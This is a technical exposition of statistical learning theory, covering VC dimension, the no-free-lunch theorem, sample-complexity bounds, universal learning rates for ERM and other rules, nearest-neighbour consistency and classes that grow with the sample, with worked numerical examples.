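In many familiar classes the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters. A threshold has one, an interval has two endpoints, and a rectangle has four sides. But the number of parameters does not limit the VC dimension in general. For example, the classifiers on the real line that output +1 when sin(wx) is positive and −1 otherwise have only one parameter, w, but their VC dimension is infinite.

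*Seminar* proves that this class shatters the inputs 0.1, 0.01, …, 10⁻ᵐ for every m. Given labels y₁, …, yₘ, let cⱼ be 0 if yⱼ = +1 and 1 if yⱼ = −1, and set

w = π(1 + 10c₁ + 10²c₂ + … + 10ᵐcₘ).

At the input 10⁻ⁱ, the terms with j > i contribute even multiples of π to wx, which do not affect the sine. The term with j = i contributes πcᵢ. The remaining terms sum to a value strictly between 0 and π. The sine is therefore positive if cᵢ = 0 and negative if cᵢ = 1, as required.

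For example, the formula gives w = 101π for the labels +1, −1, +1. At x = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, wx is 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π, whose sines are positive, negative and positive.

The construction stores each label in a decimal digit of w/π, which works for any number of labels because an exact real number can have unlimited digits. If the parameter is limited to 64 bits, the class has at most 2⁶⁴ members, so its VC dimension is at most 64 and uniform convergence holds. Sine classifiers with real parameters fail because the parameter has unlimited precision and the function is sensitive to all of it. Thresholds also have a real parameter, but changing digits far past the decimal point alters few predictions.

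The class does not shatter every set. For example, it cannot assign the labels +1, +1, −1, +1 to the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4. Up to multiples of 2π, the first two labels require w to lie between 0 and π/2, and the third then requires w to be at least π/3. But sin(4w) is negative for all such w, so the fourth label must be −1.

Matching values is harder than matching signs. Harman, Kulkarni and Narayanan show that sin(wx) can come arbitrarily close to any prescribed values between −1 and 1 at a set of inputs in [0, 1] exactly when the inputs are linearly independent over the rationals. The powers of ten above are not independent. For example, if sin(0.01w) is almost 0, then so is sin(0.1w), even though every combination of signs is possible at these inputs.

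### The no-free-lunch theorem

If a class F has infinite VC dimension, no learning rule, whether or not it uses ERM, has a distribution-free guarantee. For every n, F shatters some set of 2n inputs. By the no-free-lunch theorem, for every learning rule there is then a distribution on these inputs and their labels for which some function in F predicts perfectly, but the rule's risk after n examples is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

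The proof makes the 2n inputs equally likely and labels each with an independent fair coin toss. The learner sees at most n different inputs, so at least half of the inputs are missing from the sample. Because the tosses are independent, the labels it has seen contain no information about the missing ones, so it errs on each missing input with probability 1/2, whatever it predicts. Its expected risk, averaged over both labellings and samples, is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. At least one labelling must then give an expected risk of at least 1/4 over the samples, and the proof fixes that labelling.

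The last step is to convert the bound on expected risk into a bound on probability. Let p be the probability that the risk is at least 1/8. Since the risk never exceeds 1, its expected value is at most p + (1 − p)/8. If the expected risk is at least 1/4, then p ≥ 1/7.

The constants are not the best possible. Repeated inputs leave more than half of the set unseen, so for large n the expected risk in this example is about 0.30. If F shatters a larger set, the learner does even worse. An exercise in *Understanding Machine Learning* shows that with kn inputs instead of 2n, some labelling gives an expected risk of at least 1/2 − 1/(2k). With ten times as many inputs as examples, this bound is 0.45, close to the 0.5 of random guessing.

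If a class F has infinite VC dimension, then for every n it shatters some set of 2n inputs. No learning rule can therefore guarantee, at any sample size n, a risk below 1/8 with probability above 6/7 under every distribution for which some function in F has zero risk. The distribution on which the rule fails depends on n, as it does for the class of all functions on the natural numbers, so a rule may still be consistent under every fixed distribution.

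### The fundamental theorem for binary classification

The upper and lower bounds fit together. The setting is realizable if the lowest risk in F is zero, and agnostic if it may be anything. For 0-1 loss, and under the measurability conditions that the ghost-sample argument needs, the following are equivalent:

1. F has finite VC dimension.
2. Uniform convergence holds over F at one rate for all distributions.
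3. Every ERM rule learns F in the agnostic setting, with a sample size that works for all distributions.
4. Some rule does so.
5. Some rule learns F in the realizable setting, with a sample size that works for all realizable distributions.

The first statement implies the second by the Sauer–Shelah lemma and the ghost-sample bound, and the second implies the third by the bound of twice the largest gap. The next two steps only weaken the requirement. The last statement implies the first by the no-free-lunch theorem, because the distributions in its proof are realizable. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved the part about uniform convergence, and Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth connected it with PAC learning in 1989.

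The theorem has two consequences that are not obvious from the definitions. If a class is learnable when labels are perfect, it is also learnable when they are noisy or when no function in the class fits well. If any rule can learn the class from a sample size fixed in advance, ERM can too, however it breaks ties. The bad minimisers of the earlier sections still exist at small sample sizes, but a finite VC dimension limits how large the sample must be before they become unlikely.

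Sterkenburg interprets VC dimension as a measure of simplicity and derives a qualified version of Occam's razor from the theorem. A simpler class is better because it has better learning guarantees, but these guarantee only that ERM does nearly as well as the best function in the class. A learner should therefore simplify the class only as far as prior knowledge of the problem supports. Simplicity in this sense is a property of the class, not of the individual functions in it. A class containing a single classifier has VC dimension 0, even if that classifier is the sign of sin(10⁹x).

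This distinction limits the practical advice we can draw from the theorem. A learner who knows that one of ten very complicated functions is correct can easily search all ten. But if the learner chooses the class of half-planes without good reason, ERM will reliably find the best half-plane, which may be little better than guessing.

### How many examples learning takes

The VC dimension also determines the required sample size up to constants and, in the realizable setting, a logarithm. Daniely, Sabato and colleagues (2014), in *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle*, collect the results. For absolute constants C₁ and C₂, the best learner needs at least the first number of examples below, and every ERM rule succeeds with the second:

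Realizable: C₁ (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε and C₂ (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Agnostic: C₁ (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε² and C₂ (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

The realizable setting needs fewer examples than the agnostic setting because a single error eliminates a function. A function with risk above ε fits all n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, so about 1/ε examples are enough to reveal an error. In the agnostic setting, the learner may have to distinguish a risk of 0.30 from one of 0.35 by comparing error frequencies. Random variation in these frequencies shrinks only like 1/√n, so detecting a difference of ε takes about 1/ε² examples.

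The proof of the lower bound for the agnostic setting uses d equally likely inputs that F shatters. At each input, the label is +1 with probability either 1/2 + 4ε or 1/2 − 4ε, and the learner has to determine which. This takes on the order of 1/ε² observations of each input, or d/ε² in total. *Understanding Machine Learning* proves that if ε is below about 0.088 and the learner has fewer than d/(512ε²) examples, then for any learner there is a distribution of this kind under which its excess risk is at least ε with probability at least 1/8.

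For half-planes with ε = δ = 0.05, the bounds in *Understanding Machine Learning* give a sample size of about 2,300 in the realizable setting. In the agnostic setting, the 1971 bound requires about 590,000 examples, because the largest gap between empirical and true risk must be at most 0.025 to guarantee an excess risk of at most 0.05. A lower bound that depends only on ε and δ shows that at least about 320 are needed in the agnostic setting. The formulas describe how the required sample size changes with d, ε and δ much better than they predict its actual value.

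The 1971 bound also contains a factor of about ln(1/ε) that the agnostic rate does not. Removing it requires a more careful method called chaining, which avoids counting nearby functions as separate sources of error by approximating the class with a series of finer and finer finite sets and applying a union bound at each level.

In the realizable setting, some ERM rules do need the logarithmic factor ln(1/ε) in the sample size. Suppose there are 100 equally likely inputs, all with label −1, and F contains the function that always outputs −1 and the 100 functions that output +1 on exactly one input. This class has VC dimension 1. An ERM rule may return a function that outputs +1 on an unseen input whenever one remains. Its risk then stays at 0.01 until the sample contains every input, which takes about 519 examples on average. With k inputs, the risk stays at 1/k for about k ln k examples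 on average, so getting below ε = 1/k takes about (1/ε) ln(1/ε) examples.

Here better tie-breaking would remove the problem, because the function that always outputs −1 makes no errors. For some other classes, changing the tie-breaking is not enough. Hanneke and Xu summarise results showing that any proper learner, one that must return a function from F, can incur the extra logarithmic factor. Improper learners can avoid it, for example by training several classifiers on different parts of the data and taking a majority vote, which need not belong to F.

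In the agnostic setting, ERM achieves the best possible rate up to a constant, even compared with improper learners. Hanneke and Xu add that ERM is no longer optimal if the rate may also depend on the lowest risk in the class. When that risk is small but not zero, the setting is close to the realizable one, and other rules can exploit this better than ERM.

Daniely and colleagues emphasise that for binary classification all ERM rules are equally good up to a factor of ln(1/ε).

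### Real-valued functions and random labels

Many models output a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, and the original definition of shattering does not apply to them. Counting predictions above some level as +1 and those below it as −1 can make learnable classes look too rich. For example, the functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1] whose slope stays between −1 and 1 produce every labelling of every finite set of inputs, because they can rise slightly above 1/2 at some inputs and fall slightly below it at others.

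Fat-shattering does not count such small movements. A class shatters a set of inputs with margin γ if we can assign each input a level so that, for every labelling, some function in the class is at least γ above the level at inputs labelled +1 and at least γ below it at inputs labelled −1. The fat-shattering dimension at γ is the size of the largest such set. For the functions with limited slope, neighbouring inputs in a shattered set must be at least 2γ apart, so the dimension is at most 1 + 1/(2γ), which is 6 when γ = 0.1.

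In 1997 Alon, Ben-David, Cesa-Bianchi and Haussler proved that, under measurability conditions, a class of functions with values in [0, 1] has uniform convergence at a single rate for all distributions if and only if its fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is finite for every γ > 0. For regression with the usual losses, such as squared error, learnability and uniform convergence are equivalent, as in binary classification.

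Requiring a large margin can also reduce the capacity of linear classifiers. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf cite a result for inputs in a ball of radius r and classifiers that keep every input at least a distance ρ from the separating boundary. The VC dimension of these classifiers is at most about 4r²/ρ² + 1, regardless of the number of input variables. For r = 1 and ρ = 0.2, the bound is 101.

Rademacher complexity measures capacity by how well a class fits random labels. Replace each label in the sample with a fair coin toss, and let e be the expected error rate of the function in F that fits these labels best. For classifiers with outputs −1 and +1, the Rademacher complexity is 1 − 2e. It is 0 for a single function, which gets half of the coin tosses right on average, and 1 for a class that fits any labels perfectly. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

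R(f) ≤ Rₙ(f) + 2(1 − 2e) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Over all measurable functions with atomless inputs, e = 0 and the bound is useless, as it should be.

Unlike the VC dimension, the Rademacher complexity depends on the distribution of inputs, which can make its bounds much tighter. For example, if the class contains all functions on 1,000 equally likely inputs and the sample has 100,000 examples, each input occurs about 100 times. A function gives each input a single label, so it can match only the majority of the coin tosses for that input, and even the best function errs on about 46% of all the tosses. The Rademacher complexity is about 0.08, and with 95% confidence no function's risk exceeds its empirical risk by more than about 0.16. The VC dimension of this class is 1,000, and the 1971 bound guarantees only that the gap is at most 0.71.

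## Guarantees for one distribution at a time

If a class has infinite VC dimension, no sample size is large enough to guarantee accurate learning under every distribution. A learning rule may still converge under each distribution, at a speed that depends on the distribution. Nearest-neighbour rules can even converge to the Bayes risk under every distribution, although ERM over all measurable functions can fail to approach it.

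### Nearest neighbours

The one-nearest-neighbour rule gives each new input the label of the closest training input. In the earlier example, where every label is +1 with probability 0.9, the rule errs when the copied label differs from the new input's label. This happens with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, while the Bayes risk R_B is 0.1. More data does not help, because a closer neighbour's label is just as noisy. In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart showed that the rule's risk tends to a limit of at most 2R_B(1 − R_B), so the rule is Bayes-consistent when labels are noiseless.

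A majority vote among the k nearest training inputs averages out the noise. In the same example, the risk is 0.1 plus 0.8 times the probability that most of the k labels are −1.

| Neighbours voting | Risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 |
| 3 | 0.122 |
| 5 | 0.107 |
| 11 | 0.1002 |

When the label probability η(x) varies with the input, distant neighbours can bias the vote. Stone's theorem therefore requires k/n to tend to zero as k grows without bound, as when k is about √n. For almost every input x, any ball around x, however small, has some positive probability p and contains about pn training inputs. Because k/n tends to zero, pn eventually far exceeds k, and all k neighbours then lie in the ball.

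If η is continuous at x, the neighbours' labels then have nearly the same distribution as a label at x, and a majority vote over many neighbours almost certainly agrees with the Bayes classifier unless η(x) is very close to 1/2. Stone's theorem also covers the case where η is discontinuous everywhere. Its proof uses the fact that, in a space of fixed dimension, one training input can be among the k nearest neighbours of at most a constant multiple of k other points. Replacing η by a continuous function that is close to it on average therefore has little effect on the average vote.

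In the example above, with 10,000 training points and k = 100, the vote outputs +1 almost everywhere and gets about 10% of the training labels wrong, so ERM over all measurable functions would not select it.

Stone's geometric fact depends on the dimension, and nearest-neighbour voting can fail in some infinite-dimensional spaces. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) describes a more general result, by Hanneke, Kontorovich, Sabato and Weiss, that some rule is universally Bayes-consistent on every separable metric space. A separable metric space is a set with a notion of distance and a countable subset that comes arbitrarily close to every point. A slightly weaker condition, essential separability, is necessary and sufficient for such a rule to exist.

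### Choosing the distribution before or after the sample size

Stone's theorem does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, in which the distribution can depend on the sample size. Suppose we divide [0, 1] into a million equal intervals, label each interval by a coin toss, and draw inputs uniformly. With 1,000 examples, about 99.9% of new inputs fall in an interval with no training input. The one-nearest-neighbour rule gives these inputs a label from an unrelated interval, so its average risk is almost 1/2. With 100 million examples, most intervals contain about a hundred training inputs, and the rule errs only near boundaries where the label changes, so its average risk is about 0.25%. Using a trillion intervals would raise the average risk to almost 1/2 again at this sample size, but for any fixed number of intervals, the risk tends to zero as the sample grows.

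### Arbitrarily slow convergence

Cesa-Bianchi's notes include a theorem, which goes back to Luc Devroye, that no learning rule has a guaranteed rate of convergence to the Bayes risk. A slightly weaker version, for infinitely many sample sizes, has a short proof. For any sequence aₙ that starts below 1/4 and decreases to zero, Berend and Kontorovich's result on the missing mass implies that some distribution on the natural numbers has expected missing mass above 4aₙ for every n. The proof then labels each number with an independent coin toss.

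The sample contains no information about the labels of unseen numbers, so any learner errs on half of the expected missing mass, averaged over all labellings. For a particular labelling this proportion lies between 0 and 1, so at each n it is at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/3 over the coin tosses. Therefore, with probability at least 1/3 over the random labelling, the proportion is at least 1/4 at infinitely many n. For any such labelling, the learner's expected risk exceeds aₙ at infinitely many sample sizes, although the labels are noiseless.

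A learner can estimate its current risk on held-out examples, but cannot calculate in advance how many more examples would halve it.

### Learning curves and the worst case

For many smaller classes a rate is possible if its constants may depend on the distribution. A class F is universally learnable at rate R(n) if there is a rule such that, for every distribution P, some positive constants C and c give

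expected excess risk ≤ C · R(cn) for all n.

Distribution-free learnability requires a single error bound that holds for every distribution. Bousquet and colleagues argue that this is too pessimistic for practice, where the data distribution stays fixed as the sample grows. They cite experiments from the early 1990s in which errors fell much faster than the distribution-free bounds.

Two functions are enough to show the difference. Suppose they disagree at a single input of probability ε, the first is always correct, and ERM returns the second until that input appears in the sample. The expected risk is

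ε(1 − ε)ⁿ,

which falls exponentially for every fixed ε. At n = 100 and ε = 0.1, it is less than 0.000003. But the worst ε at each sample size is 1/(n + 1), which gives about 0.0037 at n = 100 and roughly 1/(en) in general. The worst case therefore falls only like 1/n, even though no individual learning curve does.

However, a learner can infer little about a particular sample from an exponential rate with unknown constants. If ε is one in a million, the expected risk falls by only about 10% over the first 100,000 examples. The universal rate describes the eventual shape of a learning curve, so a learner still needs the distribution-free bound to calculate a sample size in advance.

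### Three optimal rates

Bousquet and colleagues prove that in the realizable setting, under mild measurability conditions, every class with at least three functions has an optimal learning rate that is exponential, 1/n, or arbitrarily slow. The rate depends on which of two kinds of infinite tree the class contains, if any.

A Littlestone tree starts with one input. Each of its two possible labels leads to another input, and so on. Every finite path of inputs and labels must fit some function in F. Thresholds on the real line have an infinite Littlestone tree, because we can keep bisecting the interval in which the threshold lies. Thresholds on the natural numbers, which output +1 from some number t onwards, have no infinite Littlestone tree, because once an input x has the label +1, only the thresholds from 1 to x remain and that branch must end.

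These trees come from a game in which an opponent presents inputs one at a time and reveals each label after the learner has predicted it. If F has an infinite Littlestone tree, the opponent can follow it down, always choosing the label the learner did not predict. If F has none, the learner has a strategy that makes only finitely many mistakes against any opponent. Bousquet and colleagues run this strategy on separate batches of the sample and combine the resulting classifiers to get an exponential rate.

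A VCL tree, short for VC–Littlestone tree, has k inputs at each node of its kth level and a branch for each of their 2ᵏ labellings. Along every path, the functions that fit the labels so far shatter larger and larger sets. The theorem is then:

- With no infinite Littlestone tree, the optimal rate is exponential.
- With an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree, it is 1/n.
- With an infinite VCL tree, convergence can be arbitrarily slow.

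This order differs from the order by VC dimension. Half-planes have VC dimension 3 but an optimal rate of only 1/n. Suppose instead that a countable domain is divided into blocks of 1, 2, 3, … inputs, and F contains every classifier that outputs +1 on some subset of one block and −1 elsewhere. F shatters every block, so its VC dimension is infinite. But a single input labelled +1 identifies the block and leaves finitely many functions, so F has no infinite Littlestone tree and is learnable exponentially fast.

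### Sequences that mislead ERM

The rules that attain these rates are not generally ERM rules. Hanneke and Xu (2024) determine the rates of ERM in the realizable setting when ERM breaks ties in the worst way. Their theorem uses three kinds of infinite sequences of labelled inputs, all with the property that, for every n, some function in F fits the first n labels.

An eluder sequence is a sequence of labelled inputs in which, for every k, some function in F fits all the labels before the kth but gets the kth wrong. Every infinite class has an infinite eluder sequence. To build one, we choose an input on which two functions in F disagree. At least one label for that input is consistent with infinitely many functions, so we fix that label and repeat the step among those functions.

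A set of inputs is a star set for a classifier h if, for each input in the set, some function in the class disagrees with h at that input and agrees with h on the rest. A star-eluder sequence consists of blocks of 1, 2, 3, … inputs, labelled by a fixed h. Each block is a star set for h even if we consider only the functions that fit all earlier blocks.

In an infinite VC-eluder sequence, the blocks again grow, and the functions that fit all earlier blocks shatter the next one. Such a sequence exists exactly when F has infinite VC dimension. To see that infinite VC dimension is enough, choose a block that F shatters and group the functions by their labels on it. If every group had finite VC dimension, the number of labellings F realises on n inputs would grow only polynomially, so F would have finite VC dimension too. Some group therefore has infinite VC dimension, and we can choose a larger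 block that this group shatters as the next one.

For classes with at least three functions, worst-case ERM has these rates:

- exponential if F is finite;
- 1/n if F is infinite but has no infinite star-eluder sequence;
- log(n)/n if F has an infinite star-eluder sequence and finite VC dimension;
- arbitrarily slow, or no convergence, if F has infinite VC dimension.

The size of star sets explains the rate 1/n. If we draw n + 1 examples and train on the first n, ERM can err on the last only if some function in the class fits the first n and is wrong on the last. The examples that some function gets wrong while fitting all the others form a star set. If no star set has more than s inputs, at most s of the n + 1 examples are of this kind, and by symmetry the last one is among them with probability at most s/(n + 1). The expected risk of every ERM rule is therefore at most s/(n + 1). Some classes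 have arbitrarily large star sets but no infinite star-eluder sequence. Hanneke and Xu show that ERM still has rate 1/n for these classes, because the functions that fit the sample eventually have only small star sets.

### Thresholds and singletons on the natural numbers

For thresholds on the natural numbers, let input x have probability 2⁻ˣ and let every label be −1. No threshold is always right, but very high thresholds have risk close to zero, so the setting is realizable. If m is the largest number in the sample, ERM may return the threshold at m + 1, which is wrong on every larger number. Its expected risk is the probability that a new number exceeds all n numbers in the sample. By symmetry this probability is at most 1/(n + 1), and because ties are possible it is about 0.72/(n + 1).

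A different learner can output −1 everywhere until the sample contains a label +1, then place the threshold at the smallest input with that label. It makes no errors in the example. If some threshold t generates the labels, the learner has zero error once the sample contains the smallest input at or above t that has positive probability. The chance of missing that input falls exponentially with the sample size.

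The class of singletons contains, for each natural number, the classifier that outputs +1 at that number and −1 elsewhere. If all labels are −1, ERM can return the classifier for any unseen number, as in the earlier example with 100 inputs. A single fixed distribution can produce the rate log(n)/n. For each t = 1, 2, …, it spreads a total probability of 2⁻ᵗ equally over a block of 2ᵗ numbers. At t = 10, each of the 1,024 numbers has probability 2⁻²⁰. After about 3.6 million examples, about 32 of them remain unseen on average, so the worst ERM rule almost certainly has a risk of at least 2⁻²⁰, or about 3.5/n. In general, block t keeps the risk near 0.35t/n at a sample size of about 0.35t × 4ᵗ. Since t grows in proportion to log n, the risk at these sample sizes is of order log(n)/n.

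Hanneke and Xu (2025) point out that a simple learner achieves an exponential rate here. It predicts −1 everywhere until it sees a label +1, and then returns the singleton at that input. They call this learner proper, which requires adding the classifier that always outputs −1 to the class. With that classifier included, the learner is an ERM rule, and whether ERM achieves an exponential rate or log(n)/n depends only on how it breaks ties.

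### From exponential to arbitrarily slow

The gap can be much wider. Bousquet and colleagues divide a countable domain into blocks of 2, 4, 8, … inputs. Their class F contains every classifier that outputs +1 on at least half of one block and −1 elsewhere. A learner that outputs +1 only at inputs it has seen labelled +1 learns F exponentially fast, because every function in F outputs +1 at only finitely many inputs.

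Suppose every label is −1 and a block of 2³¹ equally likely inputs has total probability 1/8. After a billion examples, more than half of the block is still unseen. The classifier that outputs +1 on the unseen part fits the whole sample and has a risk above 1/16. The simple learner makes no errors under the same distribution.

We can make a bad ERM rule converge more slowly than any chosen rate by giving smaller probabilities to much larger blocks. Every ERM rule still converges, because the domain is countable.

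A similar construction works for any class of infinite VC dimension. Take an infinite VC-eluder sequence and a target rate, and choose blocks in turn. For the tth chosen block:

1. Fix its total probability pₜ, spread equally over its inputs.
2. Choose a sample size nₜ so large that the target rate has fallen below pₜ/4.
3. Choose a block with at least 2nₜ inputs.
4. Make the later blocks so improbable that a sample of nₜ examples misses them all with probability at least 1/2.

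When the sample misses the later blocks, at least half of the current block is unseen. Some function fits the sample and is wrong on every unseen input in the block, so its risk is at least pₜ/2. Therefore, at infinitely many sample sizes, the expected risk of the worst ERM rule is at least pₜ/4, which is above the target rate.

A finite VC dimension can still overstate the number of examples that ERM needs in the long run. Hanneke and Xu bound the expected risk after n examples by a constant times D log(n)/n, plus a term that falls exponentially at a speed that depends on the distribution. Here D is the VC-eluder dimension, the largest block size for which the functions that fit all earlier blocks can keep shattering the next one along an infinite sequence of blocks. For example, suppose a class contains every function that labels 100 special inputs in any way and outputs +1 at exactly one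 natural number. Its VC dimension is 101, but D = 1, so the 100 special inputs affect only the exponential term.

### Noisy labels

In the agnostic setting, Hanneke and Xu find three rates for worst-case ERM: exponential for finite classes, o(n^(−1/2)) for infinite classes of finite VC dimension, and arbitrarily slow or worse for classes of infinite VC dimension. A rate of o(n^(−1/2)) means that the excess risk multiplied by √n tends to zero under every distribution, though possibly very slowly.

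For a finite class, there is a positive gap Δ between the lowest risk and the next lowest under every distribution. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that ERM over M functions returns one whose risk is above the lowest is at most 2M exp(−nΔ²/2). In the earlier example with a thousand useless bits, Δ = 0.3, so this bound falls by a factor of e with every 22 or so additional examples. With Δ = 0.001, the same reduction takes two million additional examples.

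An infinite class may have no such gap. Suppose an input has probability p and its more likely label has probability 1/2 + ε. With n = 1/(8ε²) examples, the less likely label has the majority at that input with probability at least 1/10. Choosing that label adds 2pε, or p/√(2n), to the excess risk. Hanneke and Xu place inputs of this kind along an eluder sequence, with p decreasing to zero. Because they can choose ε separately from p, they can make n very large before p falls much. So no fixed rate faster than 1/√n holds for every distribution, even with constants that depend on the distribution.

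For the upper bound, the paper shows that when the VC dimension is finite, the excess risk is at most of order √(q/n), where q is the probability that ERM's output disagrees with a best function. As the sample grows, q tends to zero.

*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* gives the corresponding rates for the best rule. Finite classes have an exponential rate. For infinite classes, the rate depends on the same two trees as in the realizable setting. If the class has no infinite Littlestone tree, the rate is e^(−o(n)), which includes every rate slightly slower than exponential, such as e^(−n/log n). If it has an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree, the rate is o(n^(−1/2)). If it has an infinite VCL tree, the rate is arbitrarily slow.

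| Class | Best rule, realizable | Worst ERM, realizable | Best rule, agnostic | Worst ERM, agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | e⁻ⁿ | e⁻ⁿ | e⁻ⁿ | e⁻ⁿ |
| Thresholds on the natural numbers | e⁻ⁿ | 1/n | e^(−o(n)) | o(n^(−1/2)) |
| Singletons on the natural numbers | e⁻ⁿ | log(n)/n | e^(−o(n)) | o(n^(−1/2)) |
| Thresholds on the real line | 1/n | 1/n | o(n^(−1/2)) | o(n^(−1/2)) |
| Half-planes | 1/n | log(n)/n | o(n^(−1/2)) | o(n^(−1/2)) |
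| At least half of one block | e⁻ⁿ | arbitrarily slow | e^(−o(n)) | arbitrarily slow |
| All functions on the natural numbers | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow |

Noise removes the difference between thresholds and singletons for ERM, but not the advantage of better rules over ERM on both classes.

### Which classes every ERM rule can learn

Infinite VC dimension does not determine whether ERM converges slowly or fails. Hanneke and Xu asked in 2024 which classes every ERM rule can learn. Van Handel's theorem answers this only for separable classes on standard spaces, where they are the classes with the universal Glivenko–Cantelli property. Bousquet and colleagues had given the same answer for all classes, but the class of finite subsets of [0, 1] is a counterexample. Hanneke and Xu use this counterexample but wrongly add that the class has no infinite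 Littlestone tree and is learnable at an exponential rate. The class shatters every finite set, so it has infinite Littlestone and VCL trees, and some distributions on countable sets make learning arbitrarily slow.

A lemma in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* shows that, under the paper's measurability conditions, every class without an infinite VCL tree is universal Glivenko–Cantelli, so every ERM rule can learn it. If uniform convergence failed under some distribution, Talagrand's criterion would give a set of inputs such that the class shatters every finite subset of almost every infinite random sequence drawn from it. Dividing such a sequence into blocks of 1, 2, 3, … inputs would then give an infinite VCL tree.

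Among classes that meet these conditions, only non-separable classes with an infinite VCL tree therefore remain unsettled. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel, 2026) describes Hanneke and Xu's two papers as a complete analysis of ERM for 0-1 loss. That is fair for the rates, but no later paper appears to have answered the question about convergence.

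### One rule with both kinds of guarantee

We might want a learning rule to achieve a fast rate under each distribution without giving up the best guarantee for all distributions at once. Høgsgaard and colleagues study whether one rule can do both in regression with squared error, where labels and predictions lie between 0 and 1.

Over a finite class of M functions, ERM finds a best function with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast under every distribution. But its worst-case excess risk is of order √(log(M)/n), as it is for any rule that must return a member of the class. A rule that averages several functions can reach log(M)/n. Suppose each label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the class contains the constants 0 and 1. Each constant has an expected squared error of 0.5, but their average has an error of 0.25. Averaging two different functions is safer than choosing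 one when we cannot tell from the sample which is better.

Q-aggregation chooses the weights of such an average by minimising a mixture of the averaged function's empirical risk and the average empirical risk of its components. Høgsgaard and colleagues prove that, for finite classes, it has both the best worst-case rate and an exponential rate under each distribution. Several other averaging methods have the best worst-case rate but do not converge exponentially, because they keep some weight on inferior functions for too long.

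For infinite classes, the two guarantees can conflict. Høgsgaard and colleagues construct a countable class and a family of distributions for which one algorithm has the best worst-case rate and another converges exponentially, but no algorithm does both. For example, if an algorithm's worst-case excess risk is of order 1/√n, then under some fixed distribution its probability of having any excess risk falls no faster than about exp(−c√n), for a constant c. If its worst-case excess risk is of order 1/n, that probability need not tend to zero.

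## Classes that grow with the sample, and penalties for complexity

If a learner always picks from the same class of finite VC dimension, its risk stays far above the Bayes risk for some distributions. The earlier argument for a million classifiers shows this if we count labellings instead of functions. Half-planes realise at most about 1.6 × 10¹¹ labellings of any 6,000 points in the plane. This is so few that, for some labelling, every half-plane misclassifies more than 45% of the points. If these labelled points are equally likely, the Bayes risk is zero and the approximation error is above 0.45.

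A learner can avoid this by using a larger class when it has more data.

### Letting the class grow

Let F₁, F₂, … be classes with finite VC dimensions d₁, d₂, …, and let fₙ be any function in Fₙ with the lowest empirical risk on n examples. Under the usual measurability conditions, this rule is universally Bayes-consistent, however it breaks ties, if

1. dₙ ln(n)/n → 0, and
2. the lowest risk in Fₙ tends to the Bayes risk under every distribution.

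The excess risk of fₙ is the sum of its estimation error and the approximation error of Fₙ. The second condition sends the approximation error to zero. The estimation error is at most twice the largest gap Gₙ between risk and empirical risk over Fₙ, and the bound from the ghost-sample argument gives

P(Gₙ > ε) ≤ 4 exp(dₙ ln(2en/dₙ) − nε²/8).

By the first condition, dₙ ln(2en/dₙ) becomes negligible compared with n, so the right-hand side tends to zero for every ε > 0.

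The proof requires a bound that holds at each finite sample size. Uniform convergence over each class as the sample size grows to infinity is not enough, because the learner uses Fₙ only with n examples and then moves on to a larger class.

Polynomial classifiers on [0, 1] show what the first condition prevents. Classifiers of degree at most D have VC dimension D + 1, and we can allow degrees up to √n. With 10,000 examples, the learner may then use polynomials of degree up to 100. The polynomial constructed earlier, which fits every training example and is wrong almost everywhere else, has degree 20,001 for this sample. It enters the class only when the sample reaches about 400 million examples, and by then it no longer fits the sample. In 1995 Gábor Lugosi and Kenneth Zeger used arguments of this kind to prove universal consistency for neural networks whose size grows with the sample.

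Statisticians had met the same problem in estimating probability densities. Maximum likelihood picks the density that makes the observed data most probable. It fails when all densities are allowed, because a density with a narrow spike at each observation can make the likelihood arbitrarily large, much as a classifier that memorises its training data can reduce the training error to zero. Ulf Grenander's *method of sieves*, set out in a 1981 book, maximises the likelihood over a restricted set of densities and relaxes the restriction as the sample grows.

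### Histogram rules

A histogram rule divides the unit square into m × m equal cells and predicts the majority label in each cell. This is ERM over the classifiers that are constant on each cell. This class shatters any set of m² points with one in each cell, but no larger set, so its VC dimension is m².

The approximation error tends to zero under every distribution as m grows. As with polynomials, this follows from Lusin's theorem, because a continuous function on the square is nearly constant on small enough cells. The estimation error tends to zero if m²/n does, which means the average number of examples per cell grows without bound. (Chaining removes the factor ln(n) that appears in the theorem.) Both errors therefore tend to zero if m grows without bound but more slowly than √n.

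Suppose that inputs are uniform, that the correct label is +1 above the diagonal of the square and −1 below it, and that each observed label is correct with probability 0.9. The Bayes risk is 0.1. The diagonal cuts m cells in half, and whichever label the rule gives such a cell, half the cell is wrong. Each wrongly labelled point adds 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to the probability of error there, so the approximation error is

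m × (1/m²) × ½ × 0.8 = 0.4/m.

Estimation error comes only from the other cells, when a cell is empty or wrong labels happen to be in the majority. The figures in the table are for a rule that resolves every tie and every empty cell in the worst way.

| Cells per side | Approximation error | Expected estimation error, 1,000 examples | Expected estimation error, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
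| 10 | 0.040 | 0.003 | below 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.020 | 0.13 | below 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.72 | 0.003 |

With 1,000 examples, a grid with ten cells per side has a total excess risk of about 0.043, and a finer grid is much worse. With 100,000 examples, a grid with a hundred cells per side has an excess risk of about 0.007. Both grids average ten examples per cell, so the estimation error hardly changes, and it would not tend to zero if the number of cells kept growing in proportion to the sample. It can tend to zero only if the average number of examples per cell grows too.

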